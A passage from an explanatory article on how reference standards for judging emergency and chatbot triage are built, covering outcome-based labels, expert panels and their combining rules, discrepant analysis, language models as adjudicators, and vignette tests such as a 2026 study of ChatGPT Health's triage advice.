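Evaluators who use later outcomes as the reference judge the nurse by facts that emerged after triage. Sax and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison assumes patients' exact needs for resources and critical care are known at triage.

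In their study, 24,181 level 3 patients were classified as under-triaged under the rules because they received a critical drug. About half of them (11,984) had been given concentrated glucose, a treatment for dangerously low blood sugar, and over half of those were taking insulin or another drug that lowers blood sugar. Some may have arrived with low blood sugar that the nurse overlooked, while others may have developed it as they waited for hours without food. A rule that flags patients on these drugs could help both groups, but the nurse could have measured low blood sugar at triage only in the first group.

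Scoring each triage decision by the patient's outcome can reward bad policy. Of the 1,000 men with chest pain in the earlier example, 30 are having heart attacks, but nobody can yet tell which 30. If the final diagnosis is the reference, nurses who put all the men in level 2 over-triage 970 of them, while nurses who put them all in level 3 under-triage only 30 and are right 97% of the time. Level 3 therefore scores better, even though it makes every man with a heart attack wait longer.

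Comparing groups avoids part of the problem, because a tester can ask whether patients in level 2 have more heart attacks than patients in level 3 without calling any single decision wrong. If 3% of level 2 patients and 0.1% of level 3 patients have heart attacks, the nurses have separated higher from lower risk using what they knew at the time. But the tester still has to judge how much risk justifies hurrying, because outcomes alone don't determine that.

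### Patients who drop out of the records

An outcome can serve as a reference only if somebody records it. The Californian study excluded people who left before a clinician saw them or against medical advice. Some may have left because a nurse gave them a low triage level and they grew tired of waiting, so the study may have excluded patients for whom a triage mistake mattered a great deal. Its rules were also based only on events during the emergency visit and the decision to admit, discharge or transfer. A woman sent home with a diagnosis of indigestion who came back two days later with a heart attack would count as correctly triaged on her first visit if she had used few resources.

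The gap is wider for symptom checkers, which advise many people to stay at home. Suppose a developer traces 700 of 1,000 users who received that advice and finds that three of them needed emergency care. The developer might report a rate of 0.4%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 0.3%, if none of the 300 missing users needed emergency care, to 30.3%, if all of them did. The upper figure is far too pessimistic, but people who are in hospital or dead are less likely to answer a follow-up survey, so the missing users could easily be worse off than the others. Just six emergencies among them would triple the total from three to nine.

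### Errors that a panel would approve

Despite these failures, outcomes can reveal errors that clinicians share. If triage nurses and expert panels both underrate infections in old people, researchers can find the error by looking at the patients who later collapse. Whether a patient collapses also doesn't depend on how persuasive the case notes were or who sat on the panel. With millions of visits, researchers can look for such patterns in small groups of patients and repeat the analysis each year with little effort. Hinson, the Johns Hopkins researcher, tells Brooks that clinicians very rarely learn what happened to the patients they triaged, so showing them outcomes could also help them correct their habits.

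In the Californian data, Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of under-triage than White patients after adjustment for vital signs, other illnesses and the hospital. They also had a 4.6% higher risk of over-triage. Unequal care could distort both results. If doctors ordered fewer tests for Black patients, more of them would use fewer than two kinds of resource, which would inflate their over-triage rate. Fewer tests and treatments would also tend to hide under-triage, so the higher under-triage risk is harder to dismiss as an artifact of the reference.

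In a 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Philip Jarrett and colleagues used patients' later outcomes to test language models for prejudice that clinicians may share. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes how they used emergency records from Stanford Medicine in California and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to pair patients who looked equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated. Three open-source language models then chose which patient in each pair should go first.

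HealthDay's *Large Language Models May Aid Emergency Department Triage* (2024) reports on an earlier study in which a model also compared pairs of emergency patients, but the correct answer was the patient whom staff had rated more urgent. The model chose that patient in 8,940 of 10,000 pairs. A model that had learned the staff's prejudices would have scored well on that test, but in Jarrett and colleagues' test the same prejudices would lower its score whenever they led it to pass over a patient who then got worse.

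Given neutral clinical summaries, all three models performed well above chance at choosing the patient who would deteriorate. The researchers then added 18 kinds of detail, in a total of 221,556 comparisons. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports that describing the deteriorating patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department switched the model's choice to the other patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, with a harmful shift in every model and dataset. Mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies switched the choice in up to 9.5%. Race, language and insurance status produced no consistent harmful shift.

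Stigmatising phrases such as "17 visits in the past 12 months" did more harm than phrases such as "established patient with multiple chronic conditions" in every comparison, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. This difference is stronger evidence of prejudice than the effect of the label alone, because a history of frequent visits could be medically relevant.

The 9.4% is not an estimate of how many patients such a model would harm. The researchers added the frequent-visitor label to the patient who deteriorated, so any tendency to downgrade frequent visitors counted as a mistake. If they had added it to the other patient, the same tendency would have produced the right answer more often. A real waiting room also holds more than two people, and most of them don't look equally ill. Finally, the deteriorations occurred under the care these patients received, so a patient whom the staff saved by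 acting quickly could not be counted as the one who should have gone first.

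## Expert panels, majority votes and adjudication

If prompt treatment keeps a patient out of intensive care, no later outcome will show that he was urgent, but clinicians who read his notes can still judge that he was. To turn their opinions into a reference standard, a tester has to decide whom to ask, what to show them and how to combine their answers. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 studies in which panels decided which disease each patient had. Of these, 83% lacked details that another team would need to repeat the procedure. The review is old and concerns diagnosis, but a triage panel involves the same decisions.

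### Choosing the experts and what they see

Of the 63 studies that stated panel size, 29 used two members and 18 used three. Bertens and colleagues consider these numbers low, since researchers use panels for difficult cases. They also advise using the same members for every patient where possible. If there are too many cases for one panel, researchers can at least check whether two panels give similar answers. *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of an ear condition, divided six specialists into two panels and had both assess 20 of the patients.

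The panelists' profession also matters in triage. A nurse knows what can be learned in a few minutes at the front desk, while a cardiologist mostly sees patients whose chest pain turned out to come from the heart. A panel of cardiologists might therefore rate chest pain as more urgent than a panel of nurses would, and the same system could score well against one panel and badly against the other.

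Nearly all the panels in the review worked from written summaries, and only nine studies supplied original material such as scans. Whoever writes the summary decides which facts the panel can weigh. For triage, the summary should include only what was known when the patient arrived, but 21 of the studies also gave their panels follow-up information. Using later information makes sense for diagnosis, because a tumour found in March was probably there in January, but urgency depends on the harm expected at triage.

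*Symptom checkers*, a review of the evidence on these programs, nevertheless recommends, with good reason, that panels wait for follow-up before deciding which action would have been appropriate. None of the studies it covers investigated all the users whom a program had given low priority, or even a random sample of them, so none looked for the emergencies that the program had missed. A panel could meet both needs by rating each case twice, first on the information available at triage and again after follow-up. The first rating would serve as the reference for urgency, and the second would show which cases need closer review.

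### Combining the ratings

Panel members should first rate each case alone, so that the most senior or talkative member doesn't set the answer for everyone. Only 24 of the 81 studies reported doing this. The tester then needs a rule for combining the ratings into one label.

Suppose seven nurses rate how urgently a 70-year-old woman needs care after feeling dizzy since the morning. Two choose level 2, two choose level 3 and three choose level 4. The system under test puts her in level 3.

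| Rule | Panel's label | Verdict on the system |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | Level 4 | Over-triage |
| Median (middle) answer | Level 3 | Correct |
| Most urgent answer | Level 2 | Under-triage |
| Answer given by more than half | None | Not scored |
| Discussion until all agree | Probably 2, 3 or 4 | Depends on the discussion |

The median is a more natural choice for a triage scale than the most common answer because it uses the order of the levels. Taking the most common answer puts the woman in level 4, which three nurses chose, even though the other four all wanted her seen sooner. With an odd number of raters, the median amounts to a series of majority votes on whether the patient belongs at or above each level. Only two of the seven nurses thought she belonged in level 2 or above, but four thought she belonged in level 3 or above, so the median puts her in level 3.

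Using the panel's most urgent answer as the reference label guards against missed emergencies, but larger panels are more likely to produce labels that are too urgent. If each nurse has a 10% chance of choosing too urgent a level, and they err independently, a panel of three produces too urgent a label 27% of the time and a panel of seven 52% of the time. A system could therefore appear to under-triage more patients because the tester recruited more nurses.

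Some cases produce a tie or no majority. Only 29 of the 81 studies explained how they handled disagreements. Most of those used discussion or an additional expert, and one counted the disease as absent whenever the panel could not agree. In triage, the equivalent would be to assign every disputed patient to the less urgent level. *BV score differentiates viral from bacterial-viral co-infection in adenovirus PCR positive children* used the diagnosis at discharge as a third vote when only two paediatricians had reviewed a child, and labelled cases without a majority "indeterminate". *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) puts cases that divide clinicians between two adjacent levels in a separate group of edge cases.

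Dropping the ties makes the test easier. Suppose a panel reaches a majority on 80 of 100 cases, and the system matches 72 of them. Its score is 90% if the tester discards the other 20 cases, 72% if they count as errors, and 92% if they count as correct. The tester can publish the last two figures without extra work. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suggests a similar double calculation for tests that return unclear results, and warns that leaving out difficult cases makes a test look better than it will be in use.

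### What more raters can repair

More raters reduce random error. Suppose nurses judge only whether a patient is urgent, each has an 80% chance of giving the answer that a full account of the risks would support, and their errors are independent. A majority vote of three nurses then gives that answer 90% of the time, a vote of five 94% and a vote of seven 97%.

Enlarging a panel can make its labels more consistent but more often wrong. Suppose each nurse, judging independently, has only a 40% chance of recognising that an old man with a serious infection and no fever is urgent. The majority vote will be correct 35% of the time with a panel of three, and only 29% with a panel of seven.

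Real panels usually fall between these two cases, because their members share some errors and not others. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* ratings is as precise as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ratings. With a correlation of 0.3, three raters are worth 1.9 independent ones and ten are worth 2.7. However many the tester adds, the number never exceeds 1/ρ, or 3.3. Beyond a handful of similar raters, it would be more useful to find people with different training or to give the panel better information.

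### What discussion adds

In the simplest form of adjudication, two clinicians rate every case and a third, usually more senior, settles the disagreements. If only two answers are possible, the result is the same as a majority vote of all three. This saves the third clinician's time, but it makes the labels more reliable only if that clinician is a better judge than the other two.

Discussion can catch more than a majority vote, because a panel member who has noticed something can show it to the rest. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, had three retina specialists grade nearly 2,000 photographs of eyes for damage caused by diabetes. The specialists first worked alone, then discussed every photograph on which they differed until they agreed. Measured against the final consensus, individual specialists had found 74 to 82%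 of the photographs with at least moderate disease when working alone. A majority vote of their first grades identified 88%, and the other 12% were identified only through discussion.

These figures measure how far the specialists moved from their first answers rather than how accurate they were, because the same three people produced the consensus. They also did not discuss photographs on which they had all initially agreed, so any damage that all three missed went uncorrected.

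Discussion helped because many of the errors concerned visible details, which one grader can point out for the others to check. Krause and colleagues also compared the consensus with the majority vote of three general ophthalmologists, and a retina specialist examined the 193 photographs on which the two differed. In 36% of these, the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels), and 20% involved artifacts such as dust on the lens.

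Triage panels have few facts that can settle a disagreement. If one nurse notices that a dizzy woman takes blood thinners, the others may change their minds at once. But if they differ over how much risk is acceptable, no fact can settle the question, and the group will compromise or give in to its most determined member. Bertens and colleagues say that panel members' influence on one another can help or harm, and that more research is needed on whether group decisions are better than combining individual ones.

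The eye specialists' consensus also rested partly on convention. They found that the official definitions left grey areas between grades, and they resolved many of their disagreements by agreeing on more precise definitions. Another panel might have drawn the boundaries elsewhere. Still, the consensus was more sensitive to improvements in the AI model than the majority vote was. When the researchers gave the model higher-resolution images, its AUC for detecting mild or worse disease rose from 0.952 to 0.984 against the consensus, but by less than 1% against the majority vote. The researchers had also used consensus grades on other photographs to choose the model's settings, so the model may have picked up some of the specialists' conventions.

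### The obstetric Delphi study

A panel can also agree on its conventions before it judges any patients. *Validating obstetric triage systems, what are we really measuring* reports a four-round modified Delphi study, carried out at a hospital in Gothenburg between 2021 and 2023, in which a panel tried to agree on which events should mark a pregnant patient as urgent.

1. Seven obstetricians and three midwives read descriptions of alarming symptoms, drawn up from the records of 380 consecutive visits, and named the conditions they would worry about. This produced a list of 63.
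2. Six of the obstetricians met and decided what they would do at once for a severe case of each condition that they would not do for a milder one. They named 40 interventions. The researchers removed those that the hospital's triage system already prescribed, which left 30.
3. The six obstetricians reviewed and approved the list by email.
4. Four of them graded each intervention anonymously as directly lifesaving, potentially lifesaving or neither, then discussed the grades until they all agreed. They split one intervention in two, for a total of 31.

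Resuscitation is in the top grade, an antibiotic drip in the middle grade and repeated laboratory tests within six hours in the lowest. For most treatments on the list, hospital admission counts only when the patient also needs the treatment. A woman in normal labour needs a bed, but a woman with severe pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy, also needs drugs immediately.

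Unlike outcomes such as death, this approach counts a patient saved by an emergency operation as urgent, because the operation is a marker of urgency. But the markers depend on doctors' decisions, which the triage level can influence.

The 100% consensus is less impressive than it sounds. The panel shrank from ten people to four, partly because anyone who missed a round had to leave. All of them worked in the same department, and the researchers acknowledge that its habits and hierarchy may have influenced the discussion. The second round was an open meeting, without the anonymity that normally protects dissenters in a Delphi study. Midwives, who do the triage in that department, had no say after the first round. The list is a reasonable starting point for similar hospitals, but the researchers still had to test it on patients.

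### Knowing how the story ended

Reviewers judge a decision more harshly if they know it ended badly. Caplan, Posner and Cheney showed this in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (1991). For each of 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had harmed a patient, they wrote a second version that changed only the outcome, from temporary to permanent injury or the reverse. They asked 112 anaesthesiologists, who did not know the purpose of the study, whether the care had been appropriate.

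Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28 points. The care in each pair was identical, yet the effect was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

The anaesthesiologists were judging quality of care, so the size of the effect may not carry over to urgency. But a triage panel reviewing a past case is in a similar position, and chest pain seems more urgent when the file ends with a cardiac arrest. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, notes that radiologists who know what happened to a patient interpret the chest X-ray differently from those who don't. It advises hiding the outcome from reviewers. Removing the last pages of the file may not be enough if the person who wrote the summary knew the outcome and chose the details with it in mind.

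### Seeing the system's answer

A panel that sees the system's answer may move towards it, which would raise the system's score. Researchers call this incorporation bias. In Bertens and colleagues' review, 53 studies addressed blinding. Of these, 23 hid the result of the test under study from the panel, and 21 showed the panel everything.

The danger is probably greater with AI systems that explain themselves, because a bare "level 2" is easier to disregard than three fluent paragraphs in its favour. In *From Days to Minutes* (2026), for example, the clinicians who adjudicated 17 disputes between an AI agent and human raters could read the agent's full reasoning.

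Hiding the system's answer from the panel also has a drawback, because the system may have found something in the record that the panel overlooked. Two of the studies in the 2013 review addressed this with staged unblinding, in which the panel gave a verdict without the test result, then saw the result and gave a second verdict. A triage study could do the same with the system's answer and ask reviewers who changed their minds to name the fact that persuaded them. If they can't name one, they may have deferred to the system.

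### Re-judging only the disputed cases

Testers often suspect, sometimes rightly, that the panel was wrong in some of the cases where the system disagreed with it. In discrepant analysis, they send only those cases to adjudicators and correct the labels. This can raise the system's score but not lower it, because nobody rechecks the cases where the system and the panel agreed.

Let *a* be the share of cases on which the system matches the panel, and *q* the share of disputes in which the adjudicators side with the system. The revised score is

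*a* + (1 − *a*)*q*

The second term cannot be negative, so adjudication cannot lower the score. If the system matches the panel on 80% of cases and the adjudicators toss a coin for each dispute, the score becomes 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.5, or 90%. The system gains ten percentage points even though the coin tosses provide no information about the patients. The panel would win the other half of the disputes, so its own score would also be 90%, but testers seldom publish that figure.

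Adjudicating only the disagreements can overstate a test's accuracy, even if the adjudicator is perfect. In an example from the FDA, a new test and an older one agree on 211 of 220 people, or 95.9%. A flawless third test is then used on the other nine and matches the new test in eight, which raises the apparent agreement to 219 of 220, or 99.5%. But both tests were wrong about seven of the 211 people they agreed on, including six who had the condition. The revised table gives the new test a sensitivity of 45 of 46, or 98%, when its true sensitivity is 44 of 51, or 86%.

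*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of methods for evaluating tests without a gold standard, says that discrepant analysis is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased. The bias arises because the system's answers determine which labels are rechecked. The retina specialists' discussions did not have this problem because the specialists reopened cases on which they disagreed with one another, regardless of the AI model's answers.

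Adjudicating a random sample of the agreements, as well as the disagreements, corrects the bias from reviewing disagreements alone. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* credits the idea to a 1998 proposal by Meier and develops statistics for it. Suppose a system and a panel agree on 800 of 1,000 cases. Adjudicators review all 200 disagreements and side with the system in 100, so its score is 90% if every agreement is counted as correct. They then review a random 100 of the agreements and reject the shared label in 10. If the same proportion holds for all 800, 720 of the agreements are correct and the system's score falls to (720 + 100) / 1,000, or 82%. With only 100 agreements reviewed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 76 to 86%.

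Adjudicators should receive disputed cases shuffled together with cases the raters agreed on, without the earlier ratings. Otherwise they will know that every case is contested, and may look for reasons to overturn labels they would normally accept.

In triage, the corrected figure still doesn't measure accuracy. The FDA says researchers can estimate sensitivity and specificity only if the adjudicating method is itself a reference standard, and no such method exists for urgency. The 82% measures agreement with a second group of clinicians, perhaps better informed than the first, so it should be reported alongside the original 80% rather than replace it. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a laboratory test for infected joints, follows this practice. It reports what the researchers found when they investigated the disputed results, but calculates the test's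 performance from the original ones.

### Language models as adjudicators

A language model can adjudicate thousands of cases for less than it costs to convene a panel once. It can review every agreement as well as every dispute, which removes the main practical excuse for reviewing only the disputes, as discrepant analysis does. How much we can trust its verdicts depends on what it has to decide.

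In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), two language models read a chatbot's advice and labelled the level of urgency it implied. A clinician who could not see their labels did the same for 16 answers, including some on which the models had agreed, so the check could have revealed mistakes the models shared. The kappa of 0.808 is encouraging, but the check is rough because it used only 16 answers and one clinician, who was also a co-author.

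Judging how urgent a patient's case is seems to be harder. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) tested models on patients' online messages. When two models agreed that a message needed urgent review by a clinician, the reference label matched only about a quarter of the time. Human annotators had also struggled with borderline cases in this category, so some of the mismatches may come from errors in the reference labels. Either way, agreement between two models was poor evidence that their label was right.

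Language models also favour their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers without knowing who had written them. They compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it, so that a model would not appear biased merely for writing well. All eight ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. Revealing the names reduced this bias by about 0.09 places, so hiding them did not protect against it.

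A triage level is a single label with no writing style to recognise, so this result may not apply to it directly. But a model that rereads a case will probably reach the same conclusion again, so letting it adjudicate its own disagreements with the panel could inflate its score. Suppose a system matches the panel on 80% of cases and the same model then adjudicates the rest. If it repeats its earlier answer in 90% of those, its score rises to 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.9, or 98%.

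Using a different company's model may do little to reduce shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors if they came from the same developer or were individually accurate. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses to general, mostly non-medical requests. They found that having the same developer made hardly any difference among the leading models, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.42 across different companies and 0.40 among three models from Google.

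The correlation was 0.56 for a group of one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. By the formula for correlated raters, the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. They were also right more than 90% of the time, and their majority vote was more accurate than that of a larger, more varied group that included weaker models. Accuracy therefore matters as well as independence when choosing adjudicators. But when three leading models all agree, the second and third add much less evidence than they appear to.

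Models used as adjudicators still need to be checked against clinicians. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five language models with clinicians on eleven criteria. Even the best model reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of the criteria, and pooling the models' votes helped little. The paper recommends validating a model separately for each criterion. In triage, that would mean checking the adjudicating model at each level of urgency, because a model that agrees with clinicians about sore throats may still fail to recognise a stroke.

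### What authors have to disclose

A reader can detect most of these problems only if the authors describe how they made the reference. The main current guideline for AI tests is STARD-AI, which Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, developed with a large international group. It adds or modifies 18 items in STARD, the general guideline for studies of diagnostic accuracy. On the reference, the STARD-AI checklist asks authors to report

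- who labelled the data, with what experience, and whether they did so during care or afterwards;
- what the reference standard was, in enough detail for others to repeat it, and why the authors chose it;
- how they defined its categories, and whether they did so in advance;
- whether the people who set the reference could see clinical information or the system's results;
- how they handled indeterminate and missing results;
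- how much time passed between the system's answer and the reference, and what treatment the patient had in between;
- a full table of the system's answers against the reference.

The fourth item would expose incorporation bias, and the fifth would reveal discarded ties. The checklist has no separate items for the number of raters per case, the rule for combining their ratings or how often they agreed, although a study would be hard to repeat without at least the first two. *The LEADING guideline* sets reporting standards for expert panels. Neither guideline can stop a tester from choosing a lenient combining rule after seeing the results. To prevent that, the tester has to publish the rule before the system runs and release the individual ratings afterwards so that others can try a different rule.

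## Written cases with an answer key

A tester who writes the cases can decide what each one contains and set its answer before any system sees it, whereas panels that judge real patients have to rely on what the staff wrote down. Researchers and developers commonly test symptom checkers on such written cases, called vignettes, according to *A Data-Driven Framework for Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes from Nationwide Triage Data*, a preprint from June 2026.

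Vignettes suit symptom checkers and chatbots because the users are at home, where nobody takes their pulse or records what happens next. Emergencies are also rare among these users. If one user in 500 has an emergency, a tester would have to follow about 50,000 users to find 100 emergencies, but could write 100 emergency vignettes in a few weeks. Every system can answer the same cases, and no patient is harmed by a wrong answer. The tester can also change a single detail, such as the patient's sex, to see whether the advice changes.

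The score depends on which cases the tester chose to write. According to the preprint, expert-written sets cover a limited range of patients and lack population weights, which show how common each kind of case is.

Someone also has to decide the correct answer for each case. In babylon's early test, three clinicians read each vignette and voted. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* used a language model to write cases that matched urgency levels chosen in advance. Other tests take the answers from clinical guidelines, the level a nurse recorded or an existing triage program. The same advice can be correct under one key and wrong under another, and a widely reported result from early 2026 depends on which key is used.

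### ChatGPT Health and the 51.6% figure

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health feature for the general public, on January 7, 2026. Two days later, a team in New York began the test that Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) report in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added objective data such as vital signs, examination findings and laboratory results. They collected 960 responses by running each of the 60 vignettes in 16 variants. The variants changed the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care.

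The prompt told the chatbot to use only the information in the message and to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask questions first:

- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

To make the key, Ramaswamy compiled guidelines for each scenario, with 75 citations from 56 professional societies. Ramaswamy and two co-authors then independently assigned levels, using the guidelines and their own clinical experience. They could give a scenario one level, making it a clear case, or two adjacent levels, making it an edge case. Half the scenarios fell into each group. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.90 (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 0.92). That interval looks too narrow, since 60 vignettes would normally give a margin of about ±0.07.

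| Accepted answer | Scenarios | Responses | Acceptable | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B | 4 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C | 5 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D | 2 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |
| A or B | 1 | 32 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| B or C | 2 | 64 | 75.0% | 1.6% | 23.4% |
| C or D | 12 | 384 | 99.5% | 0.5% | – |

The chatbot was right on 66% of the clear cases, but that average depends on how many vignettes belonged to each level. If 60% of users belonged in level A, 25% in B, 12% in C and 3% in D (invented figures), and the chatbot's accuracy at each level stayed the same, it would be right 55% of the time.

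The headline figure, that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, comes from two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The chatbot under-triaged asthma in 28 of 32 responses and ketoacidosis in 5 of 32. Treating the 64 responses as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 40 to 63%, but they aren't independent, because the 32 asthma responses all concern the same patient with small changes. A third emergency could have had any under-triage rate from zero to 100%.

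### Where the panel accepted two levels

All 33 under-triaged responses recommended C, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. They count as failures because the panel accepted only D for asthma and ketoacidosis. In 12 other scenarios, including appendicitis, bleeding from the upper gut and suicidal thoughts with an identified method, the panel accepted C or D. The same advice therefore counted as correct for probable appendicitis but as a missed emergency for asthma.

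If the panel had accepted a range for one or both of the two emergencies, the same responses would have produced very different headlines.

| Accepted for asthma | Accepted for ketoacidosis | Responses to clear emergencies | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | D | 64 | 33 (51.6%) |
| C or D | D | 32 | 5 (15.6%) |
| D | C or D | 32 | 28 (87.5%) |
| C or D | C or D | 0 | No rate |

The published key may still be the best of these. The patient with asthma had been wheezing for 12 hours despite four uses of a rescue inhaler. In the version with objective data, the patient's peak flow, a measure of how fast someone can breathe out, was 62% of its usual best. Oxygen was low and carbon dioxide slightly raised, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of impending respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health's response described the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. Waiting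 up to two days, as its advice allowed, could be dangerous.

But the answer key for the symptom-only version was still level D, even though that version left out the measurements that the researchers cite as grounds for D. The chatbot failed on 15 of 16 symptom-only variants and on 13 of 16 variants that included the measurements. The repeated inhaler use may justify level D on its own, but that is a separate judgement because urgency depends on what is known at the time of triage.

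The missing data matter even more at level A. When the message included normal findings and test results, ChatGPT Health correctly advised staying home in 66% of responses. Without them, it did so in only 5%, and the rest counted as over-triage under the answer key. One of these cases was a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding. The panel judged that this patient could stay home, but a doctor who knew only the symptoms might reasonably want to examine the patient first. Some of the measured over-triage may therefore be appropriate caution.

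Accepting two levels can also hide changes in the chatbot's answers. For the 12 scenarios where C or D was acceptable, the 99.5% figure does not show how often the chatbot chose C. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore compared its answers with one another as well as with the key. In edge cases, the advice moved away from the baseline answer in 13.3% of responses when friends or family played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% when nobody did. Of the 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care. The accuracy figures would not have shown most of them, because either level counted as correct.

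Comparisons of this kind need no reference standard for urgency. Another comparison involved a banner that links users to a suicide crisis line. In one scenario about suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and history, and in none of the 16 when it also contained normal laboratory results. Normal laboratory results do not make suicidal thoughts less dangerous, so the change is a fault whatever the patient's correct triage level.

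### What the reviewers said

*Nature Medicine* published the reviewers' reports with the replies. One reviewer was concerned that so few vignettes supported the main claim. Ramaswamy and colleagues responded by testing four textbook emergencies: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health chose the emergency department in all 128 responses. The team concluded that it recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how the patient's condition is developing. This is plausible, but the test included only two scenarios of that type, and the chatbot got one of them right 84% of the time.

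The reviewer replied that the chatbot now seemed to do better in emergencies than the paper had first suggested. Across all six scenarios, the under-triage rate is 33 of 192, or 17%. Neither 17% nor 52% estimates how often the chatbot misses emergencies, because the researchers chose the mix of cases. Adding more textbook cases would push the rate towards zero. The researchers also ran the additional cases on January 27, more than two weeks after the main test, and OpenAI may have changed the model in between.

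The same reviewer doubted that 960 responses amounted to 960 separate tests, since changing race, sex and the other factors mostly left the answer unchanged. This also limits what the study can show about prejudice. The odds of under-triage in clear cases were 1.96 times as high for Black patients as for White patients, but the 95% confidence interval was 0.51 to 7.53. Ramaswamy and colleagues rightly say that the result does not demonstrate equal treatment.

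Reviewers also objected that real users write long, untidy messages and don't make the chatbot choose from four letters. Ramaswamy and colleagues answered that standard wording let them isolate the effect of each change, and that fixed choices made scoring reproducible. They had not tested other prompts, and they added the forced choice to the paper's limitations. They also argued that their error rates were probably a lower bound, because a chatbot that fails with complete, well-organised information is unlikely to do better with less. That doesn't follow if a chatbot in ordinary use can ask for the missing information.

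They answered the objection that people having an emergency would call an ambulance rather than consult a chatbot by saying that the product is available at all hours and does not turn such users away. OpenAI's own HealthBench test also covers emergency referrals.

### Forced choice and free text

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) argued in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* that the prompt had turned a conversation into an exam. They tested five models on 17 scenarios of their own, comparing prompts like the original ones with messages a patient might type, which offered no lettered answers to choose from. Accuracy rose from 63.6% with the first format to 70.1% with the second.

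They then changed only the form of the answer in their asthma case. They gave each model the case 25 times with the four letters and 25 times without. The table shows how often each model recommended emergency care.

| Model | Forced choice | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
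| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Three models scored between 0 and 24% under forced choice and 100% in free text. Chance can't explain differences this large. The four-letter scale may contribute because it has no option for care later the same day. A model that would recommend care this evening has to choose between "now" and "24 to 48 hours", while in free text it can give both a time and a place.

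The pattern reversed with the prompts that Ramaswamy and colleagues released. On the symptom-only versions of both emergencies, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in all 16 variants, despite the forced choice. Claude Opus 4.6, which had been perfect on the Sydney team's asthma case, chose it in only 7 of 16 variants for asthma and 9 of 16 for ketoacidosis. When the researchers removed the exam-like instructions step by step, some models improved and others got worse. The title's claim that the format drives the failure is therefore too strong. Format can greatly change some models' scores on some cases, but this experiment doesn't provide a way to predict which models will be affected or whether their scores will rise or fall.

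The reply has other weaknesses, most of which Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge. Language models wrote the 17 scenarios under one researcher's direction. Language models also scored the free-text answers, while the forced-choice answers needed no interpretation, so the two conditions differed in scoring as well as format. The two judges, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, agreed on 94.7% of answers, but both were also among the models being tested. The team did not test ChatGPT Health because it was not available in Australia. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' log, the model behind the product appears as a version of GPT-5 mini, and a larger model's success is weak evidence of how the smaller one would have done in free text.

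A test with only two emergency scenarios can exaggerate a difference between products. Another team tried the original cases on OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, which under-triaged the emergencies in 12.5% of responses, according to *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*. The rate was 25% when the case gave only symptoms and zero when it included objective data. ChatGPT Health's rates were 47% and 56%, so objective data seemed to help OpenEvidence but not ChatGPT Health. The only emergencies were asthma and ketoacidosis, though, so a different response to one patient could account for the whole contrast.

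### Clear and edge cases in psychiatry

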